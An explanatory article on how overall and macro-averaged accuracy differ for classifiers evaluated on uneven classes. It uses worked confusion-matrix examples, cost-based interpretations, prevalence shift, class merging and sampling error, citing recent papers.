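# Macro-averaged and frequency-weighted accuracy for AI classifiers tested on uneven classes

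## How the two averages are calculated

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or crash reports into grades of injury. Researchers test a classifier on items whose correct class they already know, and they usually report the result as a single percentage called accuracy. The term can refer to two different calculations. Overall accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right. Macro accuracy is the average of the classifier's success rates on each class, with every class counting equally however many items it has.

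When the classes are about the same size, the two calculations give nearly the same number. When one class contains most of the items, they can differ by tens of percentage points, so a reader who sees only "90%" needs to know whether it is the share of all items classified correctly or the average of the per-class accuracies. A classifier can get 90% of items right while misclassifying everything outside the largest class, if that class contains at least 90% of the items. To average 90% over three classes, it must get at least 70% right in each.

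### From the confusion matrix to recall, precision and F1

An evaluation set is the set of labelled items on which researchers score a classifier. Its class mix is the share of items in each class, and the share in a single class k is that class's prevalence, p_k. For example, an evaluation set of 1,000 items with 900 in class A, 80 in class B and 20 in class C has prevalences of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Suppose two classifiers, X and Y, each classify all 1,000 items. Each classifier's confusion matrix counts how many items from each true class the classifier assigned to each predicted class.

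| True class | Items | X assigns to A | X assigns to B | X assigns to C | Y assigns to A | Y assigns to B | Y assigns to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 855 | 35 | 10 | 765 | 90 | 45 |
| B | 80 | 36 | 40 | 4 | 14 | 60 | 6 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Of the 80 items that truly belong to B, for instance, X classified 36 as A, 40 as B and 4 as C. Published matrices differ in layout. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, put the true class in the rows, as here. So does scikit-learn, the Python library that many researchers use to compute these scores, according to its documentation, *Metrics and scoring*. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, puts the predicted class in the rows. A reader who mistakes one layout for the other will confuse recall with precision.

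The recall of a class is the share of items truly in the class that the classifier assigns to it, so it depends on a single row. X has a recall of 855/900 = 0.95 on A, 40/80 = 0.50 on B and 4/20 = 0.20 on C. Precision is the share of items assigned to a class that truly belong to it, so it depends on a single column. X assigned 18 items to C and 4 of them belonged there, so its precision on C is 4/18 = 0.22. Y correctly assigned 14 of the 20 C items but also assigned 51 other items to C, so its precision on C is about the same, 14/65 = 0.22.

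Because recall uses only one row of the matrix, it does not change when the other classes grow or shrink, but precision does. In a two-class example from Opitz, a classifier correctly assigns 15 items to class x and wrongly adds 5 items from class y, so its precision on x is 15/20 = 0.75. If the number of y items doubles and the classifier misclassifies the same proportion of them, the 5 errors become 10 and precision on x drops to 15/25 = 0.60. Recall on x stays at 0.60.

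The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary mean is 0.55. Researchers also average the class F1 scores, either with equal weights (macro F1) or weighted by class frequency (weighted F1). Macro-averaged and frequency-weighted accuracy average the class recalls and do not use precision.

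### Two weightings of the same recalls

Write R_k for the recall of class k and K for the number of classes. Then:

overall accuracy = Σ p_k R_k

macro accuracy = (1/K) Σ R_k

where the sums run over all K classes. The formula for overall accuracy works because p_k R_k is the share of all items that belong to class k and that the classifier gets right; adding these shares gives the share it gets right altogether. For X that is 0.855 + 0.040 + 0.004 = 0.899, the same as counting 899 correct answers out of 1,000. With only two classes the formula shrinks to the share of positives times their recall plus the share of negatives times theirs, which is how *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) writes it. Either way the class mix sits inside the formula, so overall accuracy changes with the mix even if every recall stays the same.

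Macro accuracy is the ordinary mean of the recalls for each class, which for X is (0.95 + 0.50 + 0.20)/3 = 0.550. It is also called balanced accuracy, macro recall or unweighted average recall, but terminology varies between papers. For example, *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) uses "unweighted accuracy" for overall accuracy.

Opitz describes three ways to picture macro accuracy. The first is the chance that the classifier is right about an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. The second is a bet of one coin on each of the classifier's answers at fair odds, so a right answer pays more the rarer the class: 1.11 coins for an A, 12.50 for a B and 50 for a C. You make a profit only if macro accuracy is above 1/K, and betting on X's 1,000 answers would give you a profit of 650 coins. The third is the overall accuracy after rescaling the rows of the confusion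 matrix so that all classes are the same size. For X, this reduces A from 900 items to 333⅓ and increases B and C to the same number. The correct answers become about 317, 167 and 67, which add up to 550 out of 1,000 before rounding.

scikit-learn describes the same operation at the level of items: macro accuracy is plain accuracy once each item carries a weight inversely proportional to the prevalence of its class. In the example, one A item contributes 1/2,700 of the macro score and one C item contributes 1/60, which is 45 times as much. Under overall accuracy each contributes 1/1,000. (These weights amount to assumptions about what errors cost, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows.)

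Here are both classifiers, together with two rules that ignore the content of the items altogether.

| | Recall on A | Recall on B | Recall on C | Overall accuracy | Macro accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier X | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.899 | 0.550 |
| Classifier Y | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.839 | 0.767 |
| Always answer A | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.333 |
| Guess at random in proportion to prevalence | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.817 | 0.333 |

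X's overall accuracy is 6 points higher than Y's, but Y's macro accuracy is almost 22 points higher than X's. Y classifies 90 fewer items correctly than X in class A, 20 more in B and 10 more in C. Overall accuracy weights every item equally, so Y's net deficit of 60 correct answers in 1,000 lowers it by 6 points. Macro accuracy is the mean of the three class recalls. Y's recall is 0.10 lower in A, 0.25 higher in B and 0.50 higher in C, and dividing the net difference of 0.65 by three gives Y's lead of 0.217.

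The argument for overall accuracy is that it counts every item equally, so the score is the chance of a right answer on an item drawn at random from the evaluation set. Macro accuracy instead counts every class equally, and its advantage is that good results on a common class cannot make up for failure on the rare ones.

HIPE-2026, a competition in extracting relations between people and places from historical texts, made macro recall its official metric so that rare labels would count as much as frequent ones (*Overview of HIPE-2026*, 2026). The scikit-learn guide warns that classes are often not equally important, in which case macro-averaging over-emphasises the typically low performance on an infrequent class.

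### The majority baseline

A rule that gives every item the most common label scores 0.900 on overall accuracy in the example. It labels one more item correctly than X and 61 more than Y, but never identifies a B or C. This score is the majority baseline, and it always equals the prevalence of the largest class. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification* gives a more extreme example, in which a topic covers 1% of documents and a classifier that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighting, because each unit counts the same and so each class counts in proportion to its size.

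Random guessing also does well on uneven classes if it picks each class with a probability equal to its prevalence. Its expected overall accuracy is then the sum of the squared prevalences. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) calculates this as 0.5 for two equal classes, 0.1 for ten equal classes, and 0.82 for two classes at odds of 9 to 1. An overall accuracy of 0.80 is therefore strong on ten equal classes but worse than guessing by prevalence on two classes at 9 to 1, so the study recommends considering the number of classes and their imbalance when comparing accuracies between papers.

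Opitz proves that, with K classes, any rule whose guesses are unrelated to the true class has a macro accuracy of 1/K regardless of the class mix. This chance level is 0.5 for two classes and a third for three. scikit-learn has an optional adjustment that sets the chance level to 0 and a perfect score to 1. On the adjusted scale, X scores 0.325, Y scores 0.650 and the majority rule scores 0.

X has a close real counterpart. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) covers 1,477 crashes involving automated vehicles in the United States, of which 90.45% caused no injury, 7.38% a minor injury and 2.17% a moderate or worse one. The study trains an injury-severity model on real crashes plus artificial records of the rarer classes, and tests 16 ways of screening those records. Across the 16 methods, mean overall accuracy ranges from 0.861 to 0.876 and macro accuracy from 0.358 to 0.377. Always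 answering "no injury" would score about 0.90 on overall accuracy and 0.333 on macro accuracy, so every version has lower overall accuracy than that rule and improves on its macro accuracy by less than five percentage points.

A reader can also use the two formulas to calculate unknown recalls from the published averages. The version with the best macro accuracy (0.3765) has an overall accuracy of 0.8743 and a recall of 0.1758 on minor injuries. With three classes, that leaves two unknown recalls and two equations, which give a recall of about 0.95 on crashes without injury and essentially zero on the moderate-or-worse ones. The model practically never identifies the most serious crashes, and this can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 87%.

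However, a classifier can lose to the majority baseline and still be useful. Y loses to it by 6 points but finds 70% of the rarest class. This matters when interpreting *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 3,653 models that try to tell lies from truthful statements. Pooled accuracy was 74.4% when lies and truths were equally common. It rose only to 77% when the larger class held 60% of the statements, and to 83.6% when it held 90%, which is more than 6 points below the 90% that the majority rule would score.

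Loconte and colleagues conclude that the models underexploit class imbalance. That seems right, but very different classifiers can have an accuracy of 83.6% on a 90/10 mix. One with 83.6% recall on both classes would also have a macro accuracy of 83.6%. Another with 92.9% recall on the common class and zero on the rare one would have a macro accuracy of 46.4%, which is below chance.

### Why the two figures differ

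The distance between the two averages depends on one thing, namely how recall varies with class size. Write M for macro accuracy and subtract one formula from the other:

overall − macro = Σ p_k R_k − Σ (1/K) R_k = Σ (p_k − 1/K) R_k

The prevalences add up to 1, so their average is 1/K, and the deviations p_k − 1/K add up to zero. Subtracting the same constant M from every recall therefore leaves the sum unchanged:

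overall − macro = Σ (p_k − 1/K)(R_k − M) = K × Cov(p, R)

The covariance of class share and class recall is the average, over the K classes, of the product of their deviations from their means. Multiplying it by K gives the sum of these products. For X the products are 0.2267 for A, 0.0127 for B and 0.1097 for C, which add up to 0.349, the difference between its frequency-weighted accuracy of 0.899 and its macro-averaged accuracy of 0.550. For Y the total is only 0.072, because its recalls are much closer together.

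Economists call the same identity the Olley–Pakes decomposition. They split an industry's average productivity, weighted by market share, into the unweighted average across firms and a term that is positive when more productive firms tend to be larger. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025) applies it to firms in Indonesia.

With two classes, the gap between the averages is (p − ½) times the difference between the two recalls, where p is the share of examples in the larger class. On a 90/10 mix, a 10-point difference in recall produces a 4-point gap.

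The identity also limits how far apart the two averages can be. For a given class mix, the gap is widest when a classifier is perfect on every class with an above-average share and wrong on everything else. In the A, B, C example, only A has an above-average share, so the majority rule has the widest possible gap, 0.567. The gap can be just as wide in the other direction. A classifier that gets every B and C right and every A wrong would have an overall accuracy of 0.100 and a macro accuracy of 0.667.

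The two averages are equal if and only if the covariance between class size and recall is zero. That happens if all classes are the same size, if all recalls are equal, or if recall otherwise has no linear relation to class size. Very uneven data can therefore give nearly identical averages, so a small gap is not evidence that the evaluation set was balanced. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) includes an imbalanced example with a moderate gap, where overall accuracy is 0.689 and macro-averaged accuracy is 0.615.

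Often the covariance is positive, because a common class usually supplies more training examples and so becomes easier to recognise. The Reuters-21578 collection of newswire articles, long the standard test for text classification, shows the pattern clearly. Stanford NLP reports results for Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, on 90 topics. Its F1 is 80% when all decisions go into one pool, so that large topics dominate, and 47% when each topic counts equally. Some of the small topics had only about ten positive examples to learn from. (These are averages of F1 on articles that may have several topics, so the identity for accuracy does not apply to them exactly, but the cause is the same.)

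Overall accuracy can also be lower than macro accuracy. In a 2017 competition on sorting tweets by sentiment, which Opitz re-examines, one of the two winning systems had an overall accuracy of 65.1% and a macro accuracy of 68.1%. Its recalls on the three classes were 82.9%, 51.2% and 70.2%. The published recalls and accuracies of the leading systems are consistent if the class with the 51.2% recall held nearly half of the tweets. The hardest class was therefore also the most common, so it lowered overall accuracy more than macro accuracy.

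A much wider gap of this kind appears in *Unibuc* (2026), an entry in a competition to classify texts by how a human and an AI had shared the writing. On the development set, its macro accuracy was 0.750 and its overall accuracy was 0.541. Many of the errors came from one source of texts absent from the training data. The system misclassified 28,192 texts from that source that a human had begun and a machine had continued, which was 97% of the source's texts with this label. Because these errors fell on such a large block of items, they lowered overall accuracy far more than macro accuracy. A reader who saw only the 0.750 would have had no reason to suspect that the system got nearly half of the items wrong.

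## Theory: the error costs and class mix each average assumes

A gap between overall and macro accuracy shows that recall differs between common and rare classes, but which figure to rely on depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common each class will be where the classifier is used. Anyone who picks an average makes assumptions about both, usually without stating them, and simple decision theory makes them explicit.

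### Expected cost

Expected cost is the average cost of a classifier's decisions. The calculation starts from a cost matrix, a table in which c_kj is the cost of assigning an item of true class k to class j. Correct answers usually cost 0. It also uses the class mix, and the share R_kj of class k's items that the classifier assigns to class j, which comes from a single row of the confusion matrix. (R_kk is the recall of class k.) Then:

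expected cost = Σ_k Σ_j c_kj p_k R_kj

Class B makes up 0.08 of the items, and X assigned 36 of the 80 B items to A, a share of 0.45. So 0.08 × 0.45 = 0.036 of all items are Bs that X labelled A. If each of these mistakes costs 3 units, this cell of X's confusion matrix adds 0.108 to the expected cost.

Now suppose that mislabelling an A costs 1 unit, mislabelling a B costs 3 and mislabelling a C costs 10, whatever the wrong label is. X mislabels 45 As, 40 Bs and 16 Cs, which costs 325 units over 1,000 items, or 0.325 per item. Y mislabels 135 As, 20 Bs and 6 Cs, which costs 0.255 per item. Y has the lower cost even though it makes 161 mistakes and X makes 101.

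Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, argues that expected cost should replace many of the scores now common in machine learning. Textbooks teach expected cost, but few machine-learning papers use it. Speech processing is an exception, and Ferrer's earlier *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* notes that researchers there have long used it to score speaker verification and language recognition. The costs should come from people who know the application. The possible decisions also need not match the classes. For example, a brain scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests, and a cost matrix can have a column for each of these decisions.

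An expected cost of 0.255 is hard to interpret by itself because the scale depends on the costs and the class mix, so Ferrer divides it by the expected cost of the best rule that always gives the same answer. With costs of 1, 3 and 10, the best such rule is to answer A every time, which has an expected cost of 0.440 per item. X's normalised expected cost is then 0.74 and Y's is 0.58. A value above 1 means that the classifier is worse than the constant rule.

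If all errors have equal costs, the cost per item is 0.100 for always answering A, 0.101 for X and 0.161 for Y. The normalised cost is 1.01 for X and 1.61 for Y, so a user would do better to answer A every time than to use either classifier. The classifiers may still have learned something, because Ferrer points out that a normalised cost above 1 indicates a fault in the decision step. A developer can often repair this by moving the threshold at which the system switches between answers.

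### The costs implied by each average

Both averages are one minus an expected cost. If the cost of an error depends only on the item's true class, c_k, the double sum simplifies to:

expected cost = Σ c_k p_k (1 − R_k)

because 1 − R_k is the share of class k that the classifier gets wrong. Setting every c_k to 1 gives the share of all items that are wrong, which is one minus overall accuracy. One minus macro accuracy is (1/K) Σ (1 − R_k). The two sums match, whatever the recalls, only if c_k p_k = 1/K for every class, which means:

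c_k = 1/(K p_k)

With three classes, A, B and C, at prevalences of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, an error costs 0.37 on an A, 4.17 on a B and 16.67 on a C. X's 45, 40 and 16 errors then cost 16.7, 166.7 and 266.7, a total of 450 over 1,000 items, or 0.450 per item. Subtracting this from 1 gives X's macro accuracy of 0.550. Under these costs, any rule that always predicts the same class has an expected cost of (K − 1)/K, here 0.667. Dividing by this gives normalised costs of 0.675 for X and 0.350 for Y, and subtracting these from 1 gives the adjusted macro scores of 0.325 and 0.650 that scikit-learn can report.

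So macro accuracy treats a missed C as 45 times as bad as a missed A. A missed A is a false alarm, because the classifier has labelled an A as B or C. A user who ranks these systems by macro accuracy would therefore accept up to 45 more false alarms to catch one more C, while a user who ranks them by overall accuracy would accept only one.

Most real applications probably fall somewhere in between, and choosing between X and Y often doesn't require knowing exactly how much worse one error is than another. If missing a B or a C is m times as bad as missing an A, X's weighted errors over the 1,000 items total 45 + 56m and Y's total 135 + 26m, which are equal at m = 3. Y is the better choice for anyone who thinks missing a B or a C is clearly more than three times as bad as missing an A.

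Neither average depends on which wrong label an item receives. Of the 16 Cs that X misses, it labels 12 as A and 4 as B. If it labelled 4 as A and 12 as B instead, every recall and both averages would stay the same. But if A, B and C stand for no injury, minor injury and serious injury, labelling a C as A is worse than labelling it as B. If the worse mistake has a cost of 10 and the milder one a cost of 2, the swap would halve the cost of X's missed Cs, from 128 to 64. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists this among the limits of macro accuracy and concludes that the metric is unsuitable for cost-benefit analysis and for classes with a natural order. The same objection applies to overall accuracy.

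### When macro accuracy carries over to a new class mix

Costs and prevalences enter the formula only as the product c_k p_k, so a rare class with costly errors can have the same effect on the score as a common class with low-cost errors. For two classes, *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* shows that the costs and the class mix combine into a single ratio, and any two situations with the same ratio give the same normalised expected cost. Macro accuracy can therefore be interpreted either as scoring uneven classes where errors on the rarer ones cost more, or as scoring equally common classes where all errors cost the same.

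This is the re-weighted overall accuracy that Opitz describes. Opitz also proves that this re-weighted accuracy does not change when only the class mix changes, since each class recall depends on a single row of the confusion matrix. Overall accuracy lies between the lowest and highest class recall, and the class mix determines where. It could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.95 for X and from 0.70 to 0.85 for Y.

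Because overall accuracy depends on the class mix, comparing it across evaluation sets is risky. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, give a synthetic example from chemistry, where models predict properties such as toxicity from a compound's structure. They test a model on one set with 90% positives and another with 60%. On the second set, the model's recall is lower for both classes, yet its overall accuracy is higher. For example, if recall fell from 0.80 to 0.78 on the positives and from 0.95 to 0.93 on the negatives, overall accuracy would rise from 0.815 to 0.840. Macro accuracy would correctly fall, from 0.875 to 0.855.

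In medical imaging, the class mix often differs between development and use. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) notes that research in the field has concentrated on training methods and network architectures and paid little attention to such differences. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) finds, in tests on 30 medical classification tasks, that ignoring them can have severe consequences for performance assessment. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* points out that expected cost, like macro accuracy, can be compared safely between evaluation sets as long as the costs and the class mix in the formula stay fixed.

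All of this assumes that the recall of each class stays the same in the new setting. That holds if the items within each class look the same as before and the classifier makes its decisions in the same way. Statisticians call a change in class mix alone "label shift". In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider this assumption reasonable in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the symptoms and only its frequency varies between populations. When the features instead lead to the outcome, often a later event, the features within each class can change along with the prevalence, and they recommend other methods such as survival analysis.

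Recall for each class can change with the class mix even where a disease clearly causes its symptoms. Diagnostic tests tend to detect a larger share of cases, and to clear a smaller share of healthy people, in places where the disease is more common. A likely reason is that specialist clinics see more advanced illness, which is easier to detect, and their patients without the disease often have something similar. New sources of data can change recall more. The system that misread 97% of the human-begun, machine-continued texts from an unfamiliar source had a change in recall that re-weighting its old recalls would not have predicted. Recall also changes if the developer moves the decision threshold to suit the new class mix.

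If each class's recall stays the same, macro accuracy stays the same however the class mix changes, because it is the plain average of those recalls. Whether the recalls stay the same in a new setting depends on the data. A reader with labelled items from both settings can check whether they do by comparing the recalls class by class, allowing for chance, since a recall based on 20 items is imprecise.

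### Arguments for equal weights

Many papers justify a macro average only by saying that the classes are uneven. Opitz collects typical phrases, such as "due to the imbalanced dataset". Uneven classes alone aren't a reason to use a macro average. If all errors are equally serious and the evaluation set has the same class mix as the intended use, overall accuracy is the right score, however uneven the mix.

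*A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) moves quickly from class imbalance to a judgment about which model is better. On simulated data, an ordinary model has an overall accuracy of 0.88 and a macro accuracy of 0.57, which the paper reads as "indicating a poor model". A version trained with more weight on the rare class scores 0.68 overall and 0.69 macro. The paper prefers this second model for its higher macro accuracy, but it makes more than two and a half times as many errors. In a weighted average of the two accuracies, the second model scores higher only when macro accuracy gets more than about 60% of the weight. Whether it should get that much depends on what the model is for, not on class imbalance alone.

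A better argument for equal weights is that the class mix of the evaluation set may be arbitrary. If its builders collected whatever examples they could find, or deliberately added rare ones, the weights in overall accuracy reflect how the set was collected rather than how the classifier will be used. This is a good objection to overall accuracy, but it doesn't by itself justify macro accuracy, which also assumes a class mix. Its assumption of equal shares is implausible for many applications. For example, we wouldn't expect road accidents to be split equally among those causing no injury, minor injury and serious injury.

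Uncertainty about the class mix justifies equal weights only if the classes have equal expected shares. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of recalls, so for a fixed set of predictions, its average over many possible class mixes equals its value at the average mix. If someone considers every mix equally plausible, the average mix has equal shares, and macro accuracy is exactly the expected score. Someone who knows only that C makes up between 1% and 5% of items should weight its recall by a figure in that range. Opitz gives similar but looser advice, recommending first comparing the class mix of the data with the one expected in the application, and leaning towards macro scores as uncertainty grows.

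The other main argument is that rare classes matter more. They often do, because people build classifiers to find tumours, fraud and faults, and Ferrer gives this as the usual reason for balancing the error rate. But macro accuracy's weight, 1/(K p_k), measures rarity, which is a poor guide to harm. In the data on crashes involving automated vehicles, macro accuracy counts a mistake on a crash with a moderate or worse injury about 42 times as heavily as one on a crash without injury. If safer cars halved the share of serious crashes, that ratio would roughly double, though each missed injury would be no worse than before. A rare class can also be unimportant, such as a catch-all category.

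*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating medical image analysis, treats class size and class importance as separate questions because a class's size doesn't determine how much it matters. It recommends using explicit costs if users can estimate them accurately enough, and otherwise assessing each class separately.

### Weighting by the target class mix

If a user knows roughly how common each class will be, there is no need to choose between the evaluation set's mix and equal shares. The formula for overall accuracy works with any class mix. Write q_k for the share of class k where the classifier will be used, and replace p_k:

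re-weighted accuracy = Σ q_k R_k

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* recommends the same substitution in expected cost, which avoids throwing away or duplicating test items to imitate the new mix. If a user expects 60% A, 25% B and 15% C, X's score is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.725, and Y's is 0.803. The weights can also include error costs if each class's share is multiplied by the cost of an error on it, then divided by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

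| Basis for the weights | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation-set mix (overall accuracy) | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| Equal shares (macro accuracy) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.550 | 0.767 |
| Target mix of 60/25/15 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.725 | 0.803 |
| Evaluation-set mix with costs 1, 3 and 10 | 0.672 | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.757 | 0.810 |
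| Target mix with costs 1, 3 and 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 | 0.526 | 0.437 | 0.745 |

The last row gives C more weight than macro accuracy does, so macro accuracy doesn't set an upper limit on how much a rare class can count. Equal weights are too low for C if it is both fairly common in use and costly to miss.

X wins only in the first row. A user can work out in general when it wins, because X's recall is 0.10 higher on A, 0.25 lower on B and 0.50 lower on C. X is ahead if 0.10 q_A is greater than 0.25 q_B + 0.50 q_C. As long as there are four Bs for every C, as in the evaluation set, that means A must make up more than 75% of items. (This is the earlier cost ratio of 3 in another form, since tripling the cost of errors on the 10% of items outside A has the same effect on the ranking as raising their share to 25%.)

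A blend of the two averages, with weight λ on macro accuracy and 1 − λ on overall accuracy, is also equivalent to assuming a particular class mix. X leads by 0.060 at λ = 0 and trails by 0.217 at λ = 1, so the ranking flips at λ = 0.060/0.277, or about 22%. The equivalent mix at that point is about 78% A, 13% B and 9% C. It is usually easier to judge whether that mix is realistic than whether 22% is the right weight for macro accuracy.

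A user with no labelled items from the new setting can still estimate its class mix if the classifier assigns each class's items to labels in the same proportions as before. Suppose Y runs on a large number of new, unlabelled items and assigns 57.6% of them to A, 27.0% to B and 15.4% to C. Y's confusion matrix shows what share of each true class it assigns to each label, so these percentages give equations for the three unknown class shares. The solution is 60% A, 25% B and 15% C. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* reports that prevalences can be estimated accurately and reliably from the data. Its proposed workflow uses the estimates to adjust the classifier and requires no new labels.

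As Opitz explains, the recalls can also be used to predict precision in the new setting. The predicted precision for a class is its recall times its expected share, divided by the share of items the classifier would assign to it. X's precision on C was 0.22 in the evaluation set. At 60/25/15, X would assign 4.9% of items to C and 3.0% would be correct, a precision of 0.61. Y's precision on C would rise from 0.22 to 0.68. A prediction of C from either classifier would be about three times as likely to be correct, because there would be fewer As to mistake for Cs and more real Cs. Recall in the new setting can't be predicted from the old precision scores.

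### Merging and splitting classes

Macro accuracy gives each class the same weight, so it depends on how the classes are defined. Suppose we merge B and C into one class, "not A", because the user would treat both the same way. A B labelled C, or a C labelled B, now counts as correct. X gains 8 correct answers, which raises its overall accuracy from 0.899 to 0.907. Its recall on the merged class is 52/100, so its macro accuracy rises from 0.550 to (0.95 + 0.52)/2 = 0.735.

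Only 0.04 of that 0.185 rise comes from the 8 extra correct answers. Without them, recall on the merged class would be 0.44 and macro accuracy would be 0.695. The other 0.145 comes from re-weighting. A now has half the weight instead of a third, and C, X's worst class, is only a fifth of the merged class. Chance level has also risen from a third to a half, so the unadjusted figures aren't on the same scale. On scikit-learn's adjusted scale, X goes from 0.325 to 0.470, which is still a large improvement for a classifier whose predictions have barely changed in meaning.

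The merger gives Y 9 more correct answers and raises its macro accuracy from 0.767 to 0.840. Y's lead over X in macro accuracy shrinks from nearly 22 points to 10.5. X's lead over Y in overall accuracy shrinks from 6.0 points to 5.9.

Splitting a class into finer labels can reverse a ranking by macro accuracy, even when the predictions are otherwise unchanged. Suppose we divide A into n sub-classes of equal size, and neither classifier confuses them with each other. Overall accuracy stays the same. In macro accuracy, A's sub-classes together now count n times and B and C once each, so X scores (0.95n + 0.70)/(n + 2) and Y scores (0.85n + 1.45)/(n + 2). Y is ahead up to n = 7, but at n = 8 X leads by 0.830 to 0.825.

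Equal weight per class is easiest to defend when the people who drew up the list of classes meant them to be equally important, as might be true of the diseases in a screening programme. Many lists aren't like that, because they grew out of a database's field codes or contain a class called "other". Since each class's weight depends on how the list is divided, it is also unsafe to compare macro accuracies between two studies that divide the same subject into different numbers of classes, even if both used the same items.

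### What carries over from two classes to many

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted accuracy for two classes that weights each positive item by w and each negative item by 1 − w, where w is the cost of a false negative divided by the combined cost of a false negative and a false positive. If these costs don't vary from item to item, ranking classifiers from highest to lowest weighted accuracy also ranks them from lowest to highest total cost.

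In their example, a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive and 20% of the items are positive. A rule that always answers "negative" has an overall accuracy of 80% but a weighted accuracy of about 31%. A classifier that correctly labels 15 of 20 positives and 50 of 80 negatives has an overall accuracy of 65% and a weighted accuracy of 71%. Always answering "positive" would give a weighted accuracy of 69%, so the classifier is only slightly better than the best constant rule, with a normalised expected cost of 0.94. Weighted accuracy therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, just as overall accuracy does.

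They also show that balancing the classes is consistent with minimising cost when the ratio of false-negative cost to false-positive cost equals the ratio of negatives to positives. With 20% positives, the ratio of negatives to positives is 4, and macro accuracy would understate the importance of false negatives in their example. With 1% positives, it is 99, and macro accuracy would overstate their importance.

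Lombardo and colleagues simulate two business problems, predicting which customers will leave and which borrowers will default. They vary the share of positives and the cost ratio over a full grid, and they let costs differ between customers, as they would in reality. At each grid point, they generate 100 samples of 200 customers and many possible predictions for each sample, then check whether each metric ranks the predictions in the same order as the total cost does.

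Overall accuracy agrees with total cost when the two error costs are similar or when the more common class has the more costly errors. In these cases, it does better than many metrics designed for imbalanced data. Two-class macro accuracy, listed as the area under a single-threshold ROC curve, agrees well only when error costs are close to inversely proportional to class frequency. Weighted accuracy agrees almost everywhere, partly because it is the only one of the three that uses the average costs. The simulated predictions are random assignments rather than the output of trained classifiers. The grid is therefore good evidence about where each metric disagrees with total cost, but weaker evidence about how often a developer would choose the wrong model.

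Most of this extends to more than two classes. The condition for balancing becomes Ferrer's formula, with the cost of an error on each class inversely proportional to its prevalence, and weighted accuracy becomes the weighted sum of recalls in the table above. But one number is no longer enough to state the costs. With K classes, there are K costs if the cost depends only on the true class. If it also depends on the wrong label, there are K(K − 1), which is 6 for three classes and 90 for ten. Flores and colleagues mention this quadratic growth as an obstacle to cost-based evaluation with many classes. A user might group the errors into a few grades of severity, or set the costs by true class and accept the approximation.

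Costs that vary within a class are also a problem for any score based on the confusion matrix, because the matrix records how many items the classifier got wrong but not which ones. Lombardo and colleagues find that the variation mostly averages out, except when about 2% of customers or fewer bring in more than about 60% of revenue. The total cost then depends on whether the classifier gets those few customers right.

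The variation can also be systematic. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives each item its own cost, for example based on how strongly human annotators agreed on its label, and measures the share of the total possible cost that a classifier incurs. Models that get 5% of items wrong can incur as little as 1.8% of the cost, because most of their mistakes are on ambiguous items where the right answer matters less. Two classifiers with the same recall on every class could differ a lot on this measure.

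Both averages also assume that the decision about one item doesn't affect the others. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) bases the choice of metric on whether decisions are independent and whether the costs are known. Accuracy suits independent decisions with known costs. If a clinic can follow up only 50 patients a week, the relevant figures are the precision and recall among the 50 patients with the highest scores.

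## Sampling theory: how much a few rare examples move the score

An evaluation set is a sample, so scoring classifier X on another 1,000 items from the same source would give slightly different figures. The standard error of a score is the typical size of that chance variation. It is about 0.010 for X's overall accuracy of 0.899 and 0.035 for its macro accuracy of 0.550. The macro accuracy has a larger standard error mostly because class C has only 20 items.

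### The two standard errors

The recall of a class is a proportion, like the share of heads in n_k tosses of a biased coin, and its sampling variance is R_k(1 − R_k)/n_k, where n_k is the number of items in the class. Macro accuracy averages K of these proportions, which gives:

standard error of macro accuracy = (1/K) √( Σ R_k(1 − R_k)/n_k )

Overall accuracy is one proportion over all n items. If its value is R:

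standard error of overall accuracy = √( R(1 − R)/n )

The sampling variances of X's accuracy on classes A, B and C are 0.00005, 0.00313 and 0.00800. They add up to 0.01118, and the standard error of X's macro-averaged accuracy is a third of the square root of that sum, or 0.035. C accounts for 72% of the sum and B for 28%. A accounts for less than 1%, even though it has 90% of the items.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, which gives 0.88 to 0.92 for X's overall accuracy and 0.48 to 0.62 for its macro accuracy. That macro accuracy is about as uncertain as a plain accuracy of 55% measured on only 200 items. Classifying one more C example correctly would raise macro accuracy by 1.7 points and overall accuracy by 0.1 points.

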